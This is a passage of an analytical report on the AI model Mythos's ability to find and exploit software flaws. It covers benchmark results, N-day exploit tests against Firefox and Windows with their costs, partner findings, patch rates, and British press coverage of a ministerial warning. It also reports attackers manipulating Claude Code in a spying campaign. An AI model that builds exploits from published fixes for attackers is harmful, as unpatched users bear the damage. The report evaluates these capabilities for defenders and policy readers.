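Earlier comparisons had made the two models look about equal, because some used results for the weaker, early version of Mythos that AISI described in April and many of the tests had become too easy. Suppose *a* is 1 and two models' abilities are 4 and 6 points above a test's difficulty. By the formula, they would score 98.2% and 99.8%, and a difference that small could easily be luck. On a harder test, with a difficulty halfway between their abilities, they would score 27% and 73%.

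ExploitBench, which came out after Mythos, is hard enough to show differences between the models. Cheng and colleagues' test gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, along with the fix for each. Mythos ran code of its choosing with 21 of the 41. The only other model to do this did so with two, and needed a proprietary set of supporting tools. Seunghyun Lee, one of the test's designers, wrote that Mythos had carried out an attack plan Lee had once discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex.

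Mythos exploited the intended flaw in 157 ExploitGym tasks and Opus 4.6 did so in 15, with a two-hour limit per task and the usual defences switched off.

Anthropic's staff ran Mythos on both tests, although ExploitBench's designers checked the results and transcripts. Epoch's index includes AISI's results and a test that Anthropic helped to design, so it is only partly independent of what Anthropic and AISI had reported. However, Mythos's lead on ExploitBench is too large to be explained by small differences in how people ran the models.

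### From a published fix to an attack

Attackers can work backwards from a published fix to the flaw, then attack anyone who has not updated. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how well Anthropic's models could do this. They gave each model 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the core of Windows, with three attempts at each. The model first had to trigger the flaw and cause a crash, then turn the crash into a working exploit.

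| Task | Opus 4.8 | Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: cause the right crash | 11 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Firefox: build a working exploit | 2 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Windows: cause the right crash | 15 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Windows: gain full control from an ordinary account | 0 of 21 | 8 of 21 |

Opus 4.8, a newer and publicly available model, was only slightly worse than Mythos at causing crashes but much worse at turning them into attacks. These are Anthropic's own results, and the Firefox test used only the browser's JavaScript engine, but they fit the pattern on ExploitBench.

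This is probably the most worrying evidence about Mythos for an ordinary British company, because the attacker doesn't have to discover anything. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues calculated that Mythos would have finished all eight before Microsoft's automatic service for managed computers had delivered the update to any of those computers. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos triggered 13 of those and fully exploited one.

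### A surge in recorded flaws

Epoch AI could not find a good test of how well models discover software flaws that was still hard enough for the best models, so it counted public records of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations. The total was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

The timing fits the arrival of Mythos, but more searching with older models could also have produced the pattern in Epoch's chart. Suppose a company ran 100 searches of its code a month and found 10 serious flaws. With a model that found flaws 3.6 times as often, it would find 36. It could also find about 36 by running four times as many searches with the old model, even if the later searches were a little less productive.

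Spending on searches certainly rose, because Anthropic was giving Glasswing's members credits and OpenAI was supporting similar work. Epoch did not know how much each organisation had spent, so it could not compare how many flaws Mythos and earlier models found for the same budget. Its report concluded that Mythos was very capable at finding flaws, but that the size of the advance was unclear.

Counting public records is also an unreliable way to measure a surge in discovered flaws, because the count can miss most of the surge at one company and capture all of it at another. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the company groups flaws that its own staff discover, so three public records for Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs.

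### What Anthropic's partners found

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has given the most detail. It fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month during 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mythos found nearly three-quarters of the bugs fixed in April, with 271 fixed in Firefox 150 and roughly 37 in other releases. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity.

Anthropic points out that 271 is more than ten times what Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. That comparison overstates the improvement due to Mythos, because Mozilla had built a much better search system in between. The system split the work among many machines, ran test cases to check each suspected bug and removed duplicates. Mozilla credits both the models and the system for the improvement, and says Opus 4.6 had already found an impressive number of unknown flaws when its staff first tried the system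 on a small scale. Mozilla has not published a test of Opus 4.6 on the finished system with the same budget, which would have separated the two effects.

Mozilla's engineers also said they had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. But elite researchers are scarce, and no team of them had found these 271 bugs.

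Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, came closer to a fair comparison. In *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), its security chief, Grant Bourzikas, describes running Mythos on more than fifty of the company's code repositories and testing other leading models in the same search system. The other models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" but tended to stop before establishing whether an attacker could use them. Mythos went on to combine several minor flaws into one serious attack, and wrote and ran code to prove that the attack worked.

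Bourzikas gives no counts for the other models, so "a fair number" could mean a third of the bugs or nearly all of them. But this is still the best partner evidence on how Mythos differed from the other models, because every model used the same search system. It suggests that the models differed more in what they could do with a flaw than in whether they found it.

Two days after the ministers' letter, Lee Klarich, product chief at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, wrote that the newest models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks (*Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity*, 2026). The same post introduced a paid service to help customers with the threat it described.

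In May, Palo Alto Networks said it had scanned more than 130 products and found 75 real flaws in about a month, when it would normally find between five and ten, according to Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026). CIO Dive reported that the company published 26 public vulnerability records, compared with about five usually. But its staff had used Mythos, Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Klarich did not say which model found which flaws. He told Axios that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were similarly powerful but tended to find different kinds of flaw. The results are therefore stronger evidence of a general advance in AI than of anything special about Mythos.

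Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was the only one of the four to report before the ministers wrote. Its *Building AI defenses at scale*, published on the day of Anthropic's announcement, says that Mythos was more productive than earlier models at finding security problems and needed less guidance, even in code that AI tools already reviewed continuously. It gives no figures. AWS is Anthropic's main cloud provider and was offering Mythos to approved customers through its service, so its praise is weak evidence.

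### One flaw in curl

The best-known disappointment came from curl, a data-transfer tool maintained by Daniel Stenberg that has more than twenty billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) writes that Anthropic's programme had offered him access to the model, but after weeks of delay someone else ran a scan and sent him the results. The report on curl's roughly 178,000 lines of code listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team concluded that one was a real but low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

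Other AI tools had prompted between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including a dozen or more for confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found flaws at a more advanced level than earlier tools. He wrote that Mythos might do much better on other software.

As many people said, the result was partly due to curl having few flaws left. Its developers have tested it exhaustively, and it does far less than a browser or an operating system, so there are fewer ways to attack it. But people kept finding flaws in curl. By June it had twelve more confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication, according to Fort's *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that by November the developers had confirmed 81 during 2026. Developers may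 have introduced some of these after the scan, but Mythos probably missed several that were there in May.

One scan is also a weak test of what Mythos can do with a large budget. Only one of Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD found the famous flaw, and a thousand runs on curl might well have found more flaws than one scan did. The scan Stenberg received is closer to what a small software project or an ordinary company would get from trying the model once.

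### Recognising a flaw and finding one

AISLE, a security company based in Prague, made the most widely quoted argument against Anthropic's account. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models he tried detected the flaw in FreeBSD, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one worked out the whole of the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

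The small models did not have to do the hardest part of the search. Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it among thousands of files, and Fort also gave the models context and hints. For OpenBSD, he asked them to consider what happens when TCP's sequence numbers return to zero, which is one of the three things a person would have to connect to find the flaw. Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper limit on how well the small models would do in a search without help.

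A model that flags all code as dangerous would also pass this kind of test. After a reader raised this point, Fort tested seven models on the repaired FreeBSD code. They correctly labeled it safe in only 6 of 19 attempts, and one model was right every time.

In a large search, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more wrong reports than right ones. If five of a program's 10,000 functions contain a serious flaw, a model that recognises all five but wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce about 105 reports, 100 of them wrong. The small models' error rate on the repaired code was 68%. They would presumably do better on code that looked less like a known flaw, but they would have to do far better before anyone could use their reports without another way to check them.

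*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer with a background in penetration testing, describes how the security company Semgrep tried to make the test more realistic. Semgrep gave models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the files that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function. AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models inside a system that narrowed the search for them, but did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw this way.

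AISLE's record on real software is much stronger evidence than its test of small models. Between September 2025 and April 2026, the developers of OpenSSL disclosed 23 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and Fort says that AISLE found 20 of them. It also found three in FreeBSD after Anthropic had searched there. AISLE used widely available models and a system built by security experts. The system found the flaws without being given the right function or a hint, and the software's developers confirmed them.

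Fort's further claim, that AISLE matches Mythos at finding flaws, is harder to accept. He compares public credits without knowing how much effort Anthropic put into each project, and he sells a competing product. But his record shows that AI could find deep flaws in very well-tested software months before Anthropic announced Mythos. He does not claim to match Mythos at writing exploits.

Some direct evidence also suggests that Mythos was better at discovery. XBOW, a security company with access to the model, called it substantially better than earlier models at finding possible vulnerabilities, especially when it could read the source code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Mythos clearly beat GPT-5.5 in XBOW's tests on websites when both had only the code to work from. But XBOW thought GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most purposes because it was much cheaper.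 A defender with a fixed budget might find more flaws by running GPT-5.5 more often.

Another hint comes from a test in Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5. Epoch AI considered the test perhaps the closest thing to a proper measure of discovery. Mythos caused a crash in 76.7% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. This is a real improvement, but much smaller than the gap between the two models in building Windows exploits.

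### How many of the reports were right

Epoch thought Mythos's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. For a company with three security engineers, this could matter more than the number of flaws found, because people have to check every report. Cloudflare's staff similarly said that Mythos's reports were clearer, less hedged and easier to assess than other models'.

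The published rates of false alarms vary a great deal.

| Findings | Model | Who checked them | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source flaws that Mythos rated high or critical, to May | Mythos | Mostly outside security firms | 9% of 1,752 |
| Palo Alto Networks' products, May | Mythos and others | The company | About 30% |
| curl, May | Mythos | curl's developers | 3 of 5 |
| curl, November | Not stated | curl's developers | 4 of 45 |

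None of these sets includes results from an earlier model on the same code, so they cannot show how much Mythos improved. The results also depend on what the checkers counted as a false alarm. The November reports on curl came from OSS-Scanner, a free Anthropic service for open-source projects. Stenberg's team agreed that 41 of the 45 described a genuine problem, but classed only five as vulnerabilities, all low-severity, and the other 36 as ordinary bugs. He found the reports high in quality but thought far too many of the problems were labelled vulnerabilities, though his project had recently raised its own standard for what counts as one.

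The evidence on severity is mixed too. In May Anthropic said that outside firms had confirmed 62% of the 1,752 reports as high or critical. The figure on its public ledger in November was much higher, at 96%, probably because flaws that the firms downgraded were less likely to reach the ledger. At the May rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws that Mythos had by then rated high or critical would be rated correctly, which still supports Anthropic's claim of thousands of serious flaws.

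Anthropic also said that its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software. The partners have kept most of the details private, so readers have to take that figure mostly on trust.

### Few patches

A fix is better evidence than a report because it means the software's maintainers thought the problem worth their time. By 22 May Anthropic had told open-source projects about 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of fixes for 97, or 6%, according to the copy of its dashboard in Openwall (2026). Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". Schneier is a prominent security expert and, according to the Forum essay, apparently an adviser to AISLE.

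Anthropic offered three explanations. Many projects were still within the 90 days it allowed them, some had probably released fixes without announcing them, and volunteer developers were overloaded. Some developers had asked the company to slow down.

By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities and knew of fixes for 629, or 12%. These figures cover all Claude models, not only Mythos. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, only 39% of those flaws would have had known fixes more than five months later. The 90-day period therefore cannot have been the main reason so few fixes were known.

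Overload is a more convincing explanation. Companies that control their own software fixed flaws quickly. Mozilla released its fixes, though writing and reviewing them took more than 100 people, and Palo Alto Networks fixed all 75 of its flaws. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, often because developers wanted them that way. Some of these may have been wrong or, as with curl, too minor to be urgent.

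The businesses that ministers were warning can do little about an unfixed flaw in open-source software. Mythos and other models were finding flaws faster than developers were fixing them.

### Rivals and attackers

Klarich predicted in April that models with deep hacking skills would be commonplace within six months. In May he shortened his estimate, saying companies had three to five months before attackers had broad access to such models. He was roughly right about the models. By December two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models had taken over AISI's better-defended Zero Energy network, and Anthropic was selling stronger versions of Mythos. Neither fact shows exactly when a rival matched the April version of Mythos at writing exploits.

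There is much less evidence about attackers. Entrepreneur's *Companies Only Have 3-5 Months to Outpace AI-Driven Cyberattacks* reports that Google said in May it had stopped an attempt to use AI for mass exploitation. Anthropic was still restricting Mythos to selected organisations at the time, so the attackers were probably using a different model. Palo Alto Networks found no sign that anyone was exploiting the 75 flaws in its products.

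GPT-5.5 had been on general sale since April without causing a catastrophe. Some sceptics drew comfort from this, but it is only mildly reassuring, because GPT-5.5 was considerably worse than Mythos at building exploits and OpenAI sold it with safeguards that Glasswing's version of Mythos did not have. An attacker with a working exploit also still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The time and money these steps take may have held criminals back more than any lack of exploits did.

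## How the British press reported Mythos and the warning

Most of the evidence about Mythos's work on real software came out weeks or months after the ministers' letter, so in mid-April a company director would have known about the model mainly from the news. The handful of articles discussed here show how particular claims from Anthropic, AISI and the ministers had changed by the time they reached readers, but they are too few to show how the British press as a whole behaved.

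### The Telegraph and the "few months"

The Telegraph was early to report that the Bank of England planned to discuss Mythos with financial firms. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites the paper's earlier coverage. City AM, also citing the Telegraph, reported that the Bank's risk chief, Duncan Mackinnon, would chair the meeting. City AM expected the meeting the following week, but the group did not meet until 22 April.

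On 12 April, the Financial Times reported urgent talks, which sounded more alarming than a standing committee adding an item to its agenda. Reuters' *UK regulators rush to assess risks of latest Anthropic AI model* (2026) notes that the Financial Times relied on two people briefed on the talks. The business magazine Raconteur then wrote that the Bank would "meet urgently" with the NCSC and financial institutions within the next fortnight.

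El Balad, an Arabic-language news site, summarised the Telegraph's report on the ministers' letter. The summary says Kendall warned that companies may have only a few months to prepare for a possible wave of sophisticated AI attacks. It also describes Mythos as a tool considered so dangerous that Anthropic did not offer it to the public. El Balad names the Telegraph only once, after the sentence about the danger, so some of the other claims may have come from elsewhere. A paraphrase in another language is also poor evidence of the paper's exact words.

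Kendall and Jarvis made neither claim in their letter. They told businesses to plan for rapid gains "over the next year". The only months they mentioned were in the growth rate, with AI capabilities doubling every four months instead of every eight. If the faster rate held for a year, capabilities would grow by a factor of

2^(12 ÷ 4) = 8

compared with 2^(12 ÷ 8), or about 2.8, at the slower rate. That is a good reason to hurry, but it doesn't produce a deadline. Nobody can work out from a growth rate when criminals will have a model like Mythos, because that also depends on who builds one and whom they allow to use it.

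The phrase "few months" may well have come from someone's reading of the four-month doubling time. It could also have come from OpenAI's announcement on 14 April that it expected more capable models within a few months, or Kendall may have used it in an interview or a briefing. The guess was reasonable enough. Two days after the letter, Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks predicted that models with deep hacking skills would be commonplace within six months. But attributing a guess to a cabinet minister in a newspaper makes it sound like an official assessment.

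In June, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in a joint statement that AI models capable of devastating attacks on governments and businesses were only months away, according to USSC, a research centre in Sydney. This official warning came too late to be the source of the April claim, though someone who remembers both could easily confuse them.

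### What reporters added to the letter

The ministers' letter did not tell businesses that Anthropic was withholding Mythos. El Balad reported this and also quoted Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos, who said that malicious groups did not yet have tools as good as Mythos but that it was wise to prepare because they might one day. This was probably the most useful information for businesses in the coverage, and it was missing from the letter.

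Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* explained that Project Glasswing was meant to give some of the largest technology companies a head start on the flaws that Mythos could "supposedly uncover". A careful reader could infer from this that access to the model was restricted.

Other reports on the letter said little or nothing about the restriction on Mythos. The Record, an American outlet whose UK editor covered the story, wrote that Anthropic had "unveiled" the model. Its only hint of a restriction was a quotation about a "transfer window" that Anthropic and others were giving defenders. *UK Ministers Sound Alarm Over “Superhacker” AIs*, Quinn's article for the technology news site DIGIT, doesn't mention the restriction, so readers could have supposed that criminals were already using Mythos.

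Another problem with Quinn's headline is that it puts "superhacker" in quotation marks when describing what alarmed ministers, but Kendall and Jarvis never used the word. He also added figures on deepfake fraud and the "poisoning" of companies' data to show that AI attacks were already happening. Neither has much to do with finding and exploiting software flaws, the ability that worried the ministers.

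The Guardian (2026) linked the letter to Mythos in an editorial of 23 April. According to the editorial, ministers had seen the model "up close" and then warned that cyberattacks were about to become much easier and that most businesses were not ready. AISI staff had seen the model up close, not ministers, and the ministers had not estimated how many businesses were ready. The Guardian may still be right that most were not, since City AM reported that only one per cent of UK firms held Cyber Essentials. IT Security Guru (2026) carried a similar comment from the industry, that ministers were repeating the old advice because too many companies still ignored it.

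Some reports also misstated who wrote the letter. The first version of Computer Weekly's story, on 15 April, called Kendall the "business secretary", as did IoT Insider. She was the technology secretary. The business secretary had signed the previous October's letter but not this one. Computer Weekly also attributed the whole text to Kendall and left out Jarvis. These errors could have led readers to think the warning came from the department that deals with companies rather than the one that had tested the model, though they don't affect what businesses learned about Mythos.

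### From "no plans" to "too dangerous"

Anthropic had said that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Elliott's article for the radio station LBC used a more quotable phrase in its headline, *AI system deemed 'too dangerous to release to the public'*. The full headline attributes the phrase to the developer, but nobody from Anthropic uses it in the article. Logan Graham, head of the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, comes closest when he says that such capabilities could do harm in the wrong hands "and so we won't be releasing this model widely".

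The headline's "too dangerous to release" is a fair summary of Graham's reasoning, but it shouldn't have been in quotation marks. It also omits his word "widely", which matters because Anthropic was giving the model to dozens of organisations. Elliott explains this further down and adds that Anthropic hoped to release similarly powerful systems in future, but anyone who read only the headline would have missed both points.

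Variations on the phrase appeared in very different publications. *Mythos And AI Hacking* (Vickers, 2026), a feature for the parliamentary magazine The House, has "too powerful for public release" in its introduction. Reporter.gr's *Γιατί τρομάζει (ακόμα και) τους ισχυρούς του πλανήτη το Mythos της Anthropic*, a Greek version of a Financial Times commentary, reports that Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for the public but was restricting it only "for now". GB News' *Claude Mythos is an AI that's SO good at hacking* says the model's creators had been "forced to lock it away", although nobody had forced them. The Guardian's explainer, *What is Mythos AI and why could it be a threat* (Milmo, Makortoff and Down, 2026), stayed closest to what Anthropic had done, referring to a decision "to restrict access".

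Some journalists made the opposite mistake and wrote as if a public release were on its way, though Anthropic had set no date for a general release of the Preview. In a later LBC article, Clarke called the restriction a "delayed rollout". Tidy's BBC article *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'* described the security world as bracing for the model's "general release". GB News wrote that officials wanted banks to test their systems before Mythos became publicly available. City AM referred to the "release" of Mythos as though it had already happened.

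LBC's readers could have come away thinking either that Mythos was locked away or that it was already on sale, depending on which article they read. The first impression might have led a company to put off improving its defences, and the second might have led it to look for signs of attacks that nobody could yet make with Mythos.

The New Statesman complained at the time that "many people and publications" had inferred that Mythos could hack everything in the world, when Anthropic had claimed only to have found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. The complaint is partly fair, because Anthropic had not claimed that Mythos could break into every system. But it had claimed much more than finding vulnerabilities, including working exploits for every major browser.

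The same writer predicted that Anthropic would "release it anyway", as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Eight weeks later Koopman (2026), in *'Safe' version of Anthropic's Mythos model hits market*, reported in City AM that the public could now use the technology behind Anthropic's "notorious" model. The New Statesman was therefore right that Anthropic would sell something very like Mythos to everyone, but the company added safeguards to the new model, Fable 5, to hold back the hacking ability that had caused the fuss. Koopman's headline, which puts "safe" in inverted commas, describes the result fairly well.

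### What happened to "weakly defended"

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave the first public account of AISI's results before the institute had published anything. He said Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's cyber range, according to City AM. He soon clarified that the range simulated "a corporate network" and was not a wider one. The correction mattered because Mythos had failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower.

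In its evaluation of 13 April, AISI called Mythos "at least capable" of attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" systems from inside the network, but did not determine how the model would perform against good defences. Later articles varied in how much of this they reported.

| Article | Did it mention AISI's tests? | Limits it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| The Record, on the letter | Yes | Weak defences, access already gained, no security team or monitoring |
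| Computer Weekly, on the letter | Yes | None |
| Quinn, on the letter | Yes | None |
| New Statesman | Yes | Controlled tests, uncertain against good defences |
| City AM, about 20 April | Yes | Weak systems, controlled environments |
| The Irish Times, reprinting the Financial Times | No | None |
| GB News | No | None |
| The Guardian, editorial | Only that AISI had access | None |

Computer Weekly and Quinn took AISI's finding from the ministers' letter, which left out the finding's limits. The Record looked up the evaluation itself, which had been public for two days. The difference between these articles therefore came from the ministers as much as from the journalists, and Kendall and Jarvis could have prevented it by adding a sentence on what AISI had tested.

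Even The Record was not quite clear about who had stressed the limits of the tests, as one of its sentences can be read as saying that the ministers' letter did. It also began its quotation from the letter at "more capable", leaving out the preceding word, "substantially".

Quinn's second DIGIT article, *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, was far more sceptical than his coverage of the letter because he worked from AISI's evaluation. He reported Mythos's three successes in ten attempts, its failure on the industrial range and the doubt about well-defended systems. He made one mistake in the model's favour, writing that no AI had completed expert-level puzzles "before now". AISI had said that no model could do so before April 2025, a year earlier.

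The BBC's explainer, *What is Claude Mythos and what risks does it pose?* by McMahon and Tidy, also quotes AISI's statement that it could not be sure about well-defended systems. But it concludes that where there is good security the model "would, in theory, hopefully be stopped". This is more reassuring than AISI's findings justify, because its tests had no active defenders and so provided no evidence either way.

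Raconteur dropped AISI's "at least" by starting its quotation at "capable of autonomously attacking". "At least" meant that the tests had established only a minimum, and that Mythos might have been capable of more. Without it, the quotation read as a plain description of what Mythos could do. The magazine kept everything AISI said about the kind of network, which was probably more important for its readers.

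Other reports left out AISI's qualification that the networks were vulnerable. AISI had written that Mythos could carry out "multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks" that would take human professionals days. Reporter.gr's translation of the Financial Times commentary has AISI warning that the model could carry out complex multi-stage attacks, but does not mention vulnerable networks, although the translator may have dropped the words. ICAEW told accountants that AISI had found Mythos about as proficient as human professionals at planning and executing such attacks. El Balad attributed the comparison with days of human work to Anthropic, so its readers could not tell that a government body had made it.

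The Guardian's editorial compared Mythos to a burglar who can target any building, get inside, unlock every door and empty every safe. In AISI's tests, Mythos started with access to a network that had no active defenders and contained a series of weaknesses that could be exploited one after another. The comparison is closer to Anthropic's claims about browsers and operating systems, but even those did not amount to being able to break into any system.

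City AM's article of about 20 April keeps the limits on AISI's finding but adds that, according to the institute, these abilities could soon be widely accessible. AISI had written that other developers would probably build models with similar abilities, which leaves open whether they will let everyone use them.

### Who was quoted

Few of the people quoted had used Mythos, but several of those in the Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times had. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan said the model "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed", and the heads of Morgan Stanley and BNY said their banks were working with it. Reuters nevertheless wrote three days later that JPMorgan was the only bank with confirmed access. The bankers were also keen to talk about productivity, and Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley said that "AI is our friend".

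The same article quotes an unnamed executive at a European bank who had not tried the model: "If what they say is true then it is obviously serious." The executive thought it was too early to know. AISI's results had been public for four days by then and would have answered part of the question. The article doesn't mention them, which left readers with Anthropic's claims and the views of people who could not check those claims.

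The Financial Times' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI model tests limits of global cyber defences* reports that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which attackers had manipulated its Claude Code tool. The attackers, believed to be a Chinese state-sponsored group, tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. This happened months before Mythos existed, so it supports the ministers' general warning more than any claim specific to the new model.

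Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor and former head of the NCSC, appeared in both the BBC's explainer and The Record. He told the BBC that Anthropic's claims had "really shaken people", that Mythos was "just a really good hacker", and that some people saw an apocalypse and others a lot of hype. He told The Record that AISI deserved praise for bringing realism to "the frenzy", and compared Mythos to a striker who scores freely against teams with no goalkeeper but has never faced Gianluigi Donnarumma. The two sets of remarks are compatible, but a business can learn much more from those in The Record about whether Mythos could get into its systems.

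The Week's *AI arms race* repeated the BBC's doubts about hype alongside reporting from the Financial Times. The magazine asked in its headline whether Anthropic and OpenAI were "handing hackers the ultimate weapon", while both companies were limiting access to their most capable hacking models.

Coverage of Richard Horne, the NCSC's current head, differed even more sharply. Manthorpe (2026), in *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*, reported for Sky News on 22 April that Horne called models like Mythos "warning shots" and wanted organisations to act with "10 times urgency". The BBC highlighted his view that AI tools could be a "net positive" for security. A reader who saw only the headlines might have thought these views came from two officials who disagreed.

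Horne also told Sky that he did not consider AI a national security threat at present, because the new models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities". This is consistent with Anthropic's claims about zero-days, because a model can find a flaw that nobody knew about and still attack it in a familiar way. If Horne was right, existing defences would still help, as ministers had told businesses in their letter.

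Security companies had an obvious reason to talk about the letter, which told every business in the country to take security more seriously. Pilling's comment in El Balad was restrained, but a commentator in IoT Insider argued that the real problem was badly organised data and that firms needed continuous monitoring and modern systems. That may be good advice, but it is more expensive than what Kendall and Jarvis had asked for.

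GB News made the most consequential factual error in these articles, and had no security expert of its own to catch it. It said the 27-year-old flaw was in Linux and could threaten streaming services and online banking. The flaw was in OpenBSD, which far fewer firms use, and an attacker could only use it to crash machines. A British firm reading GB News could reasonably have thought that Mythos had found a flaw in its own Linux servers.
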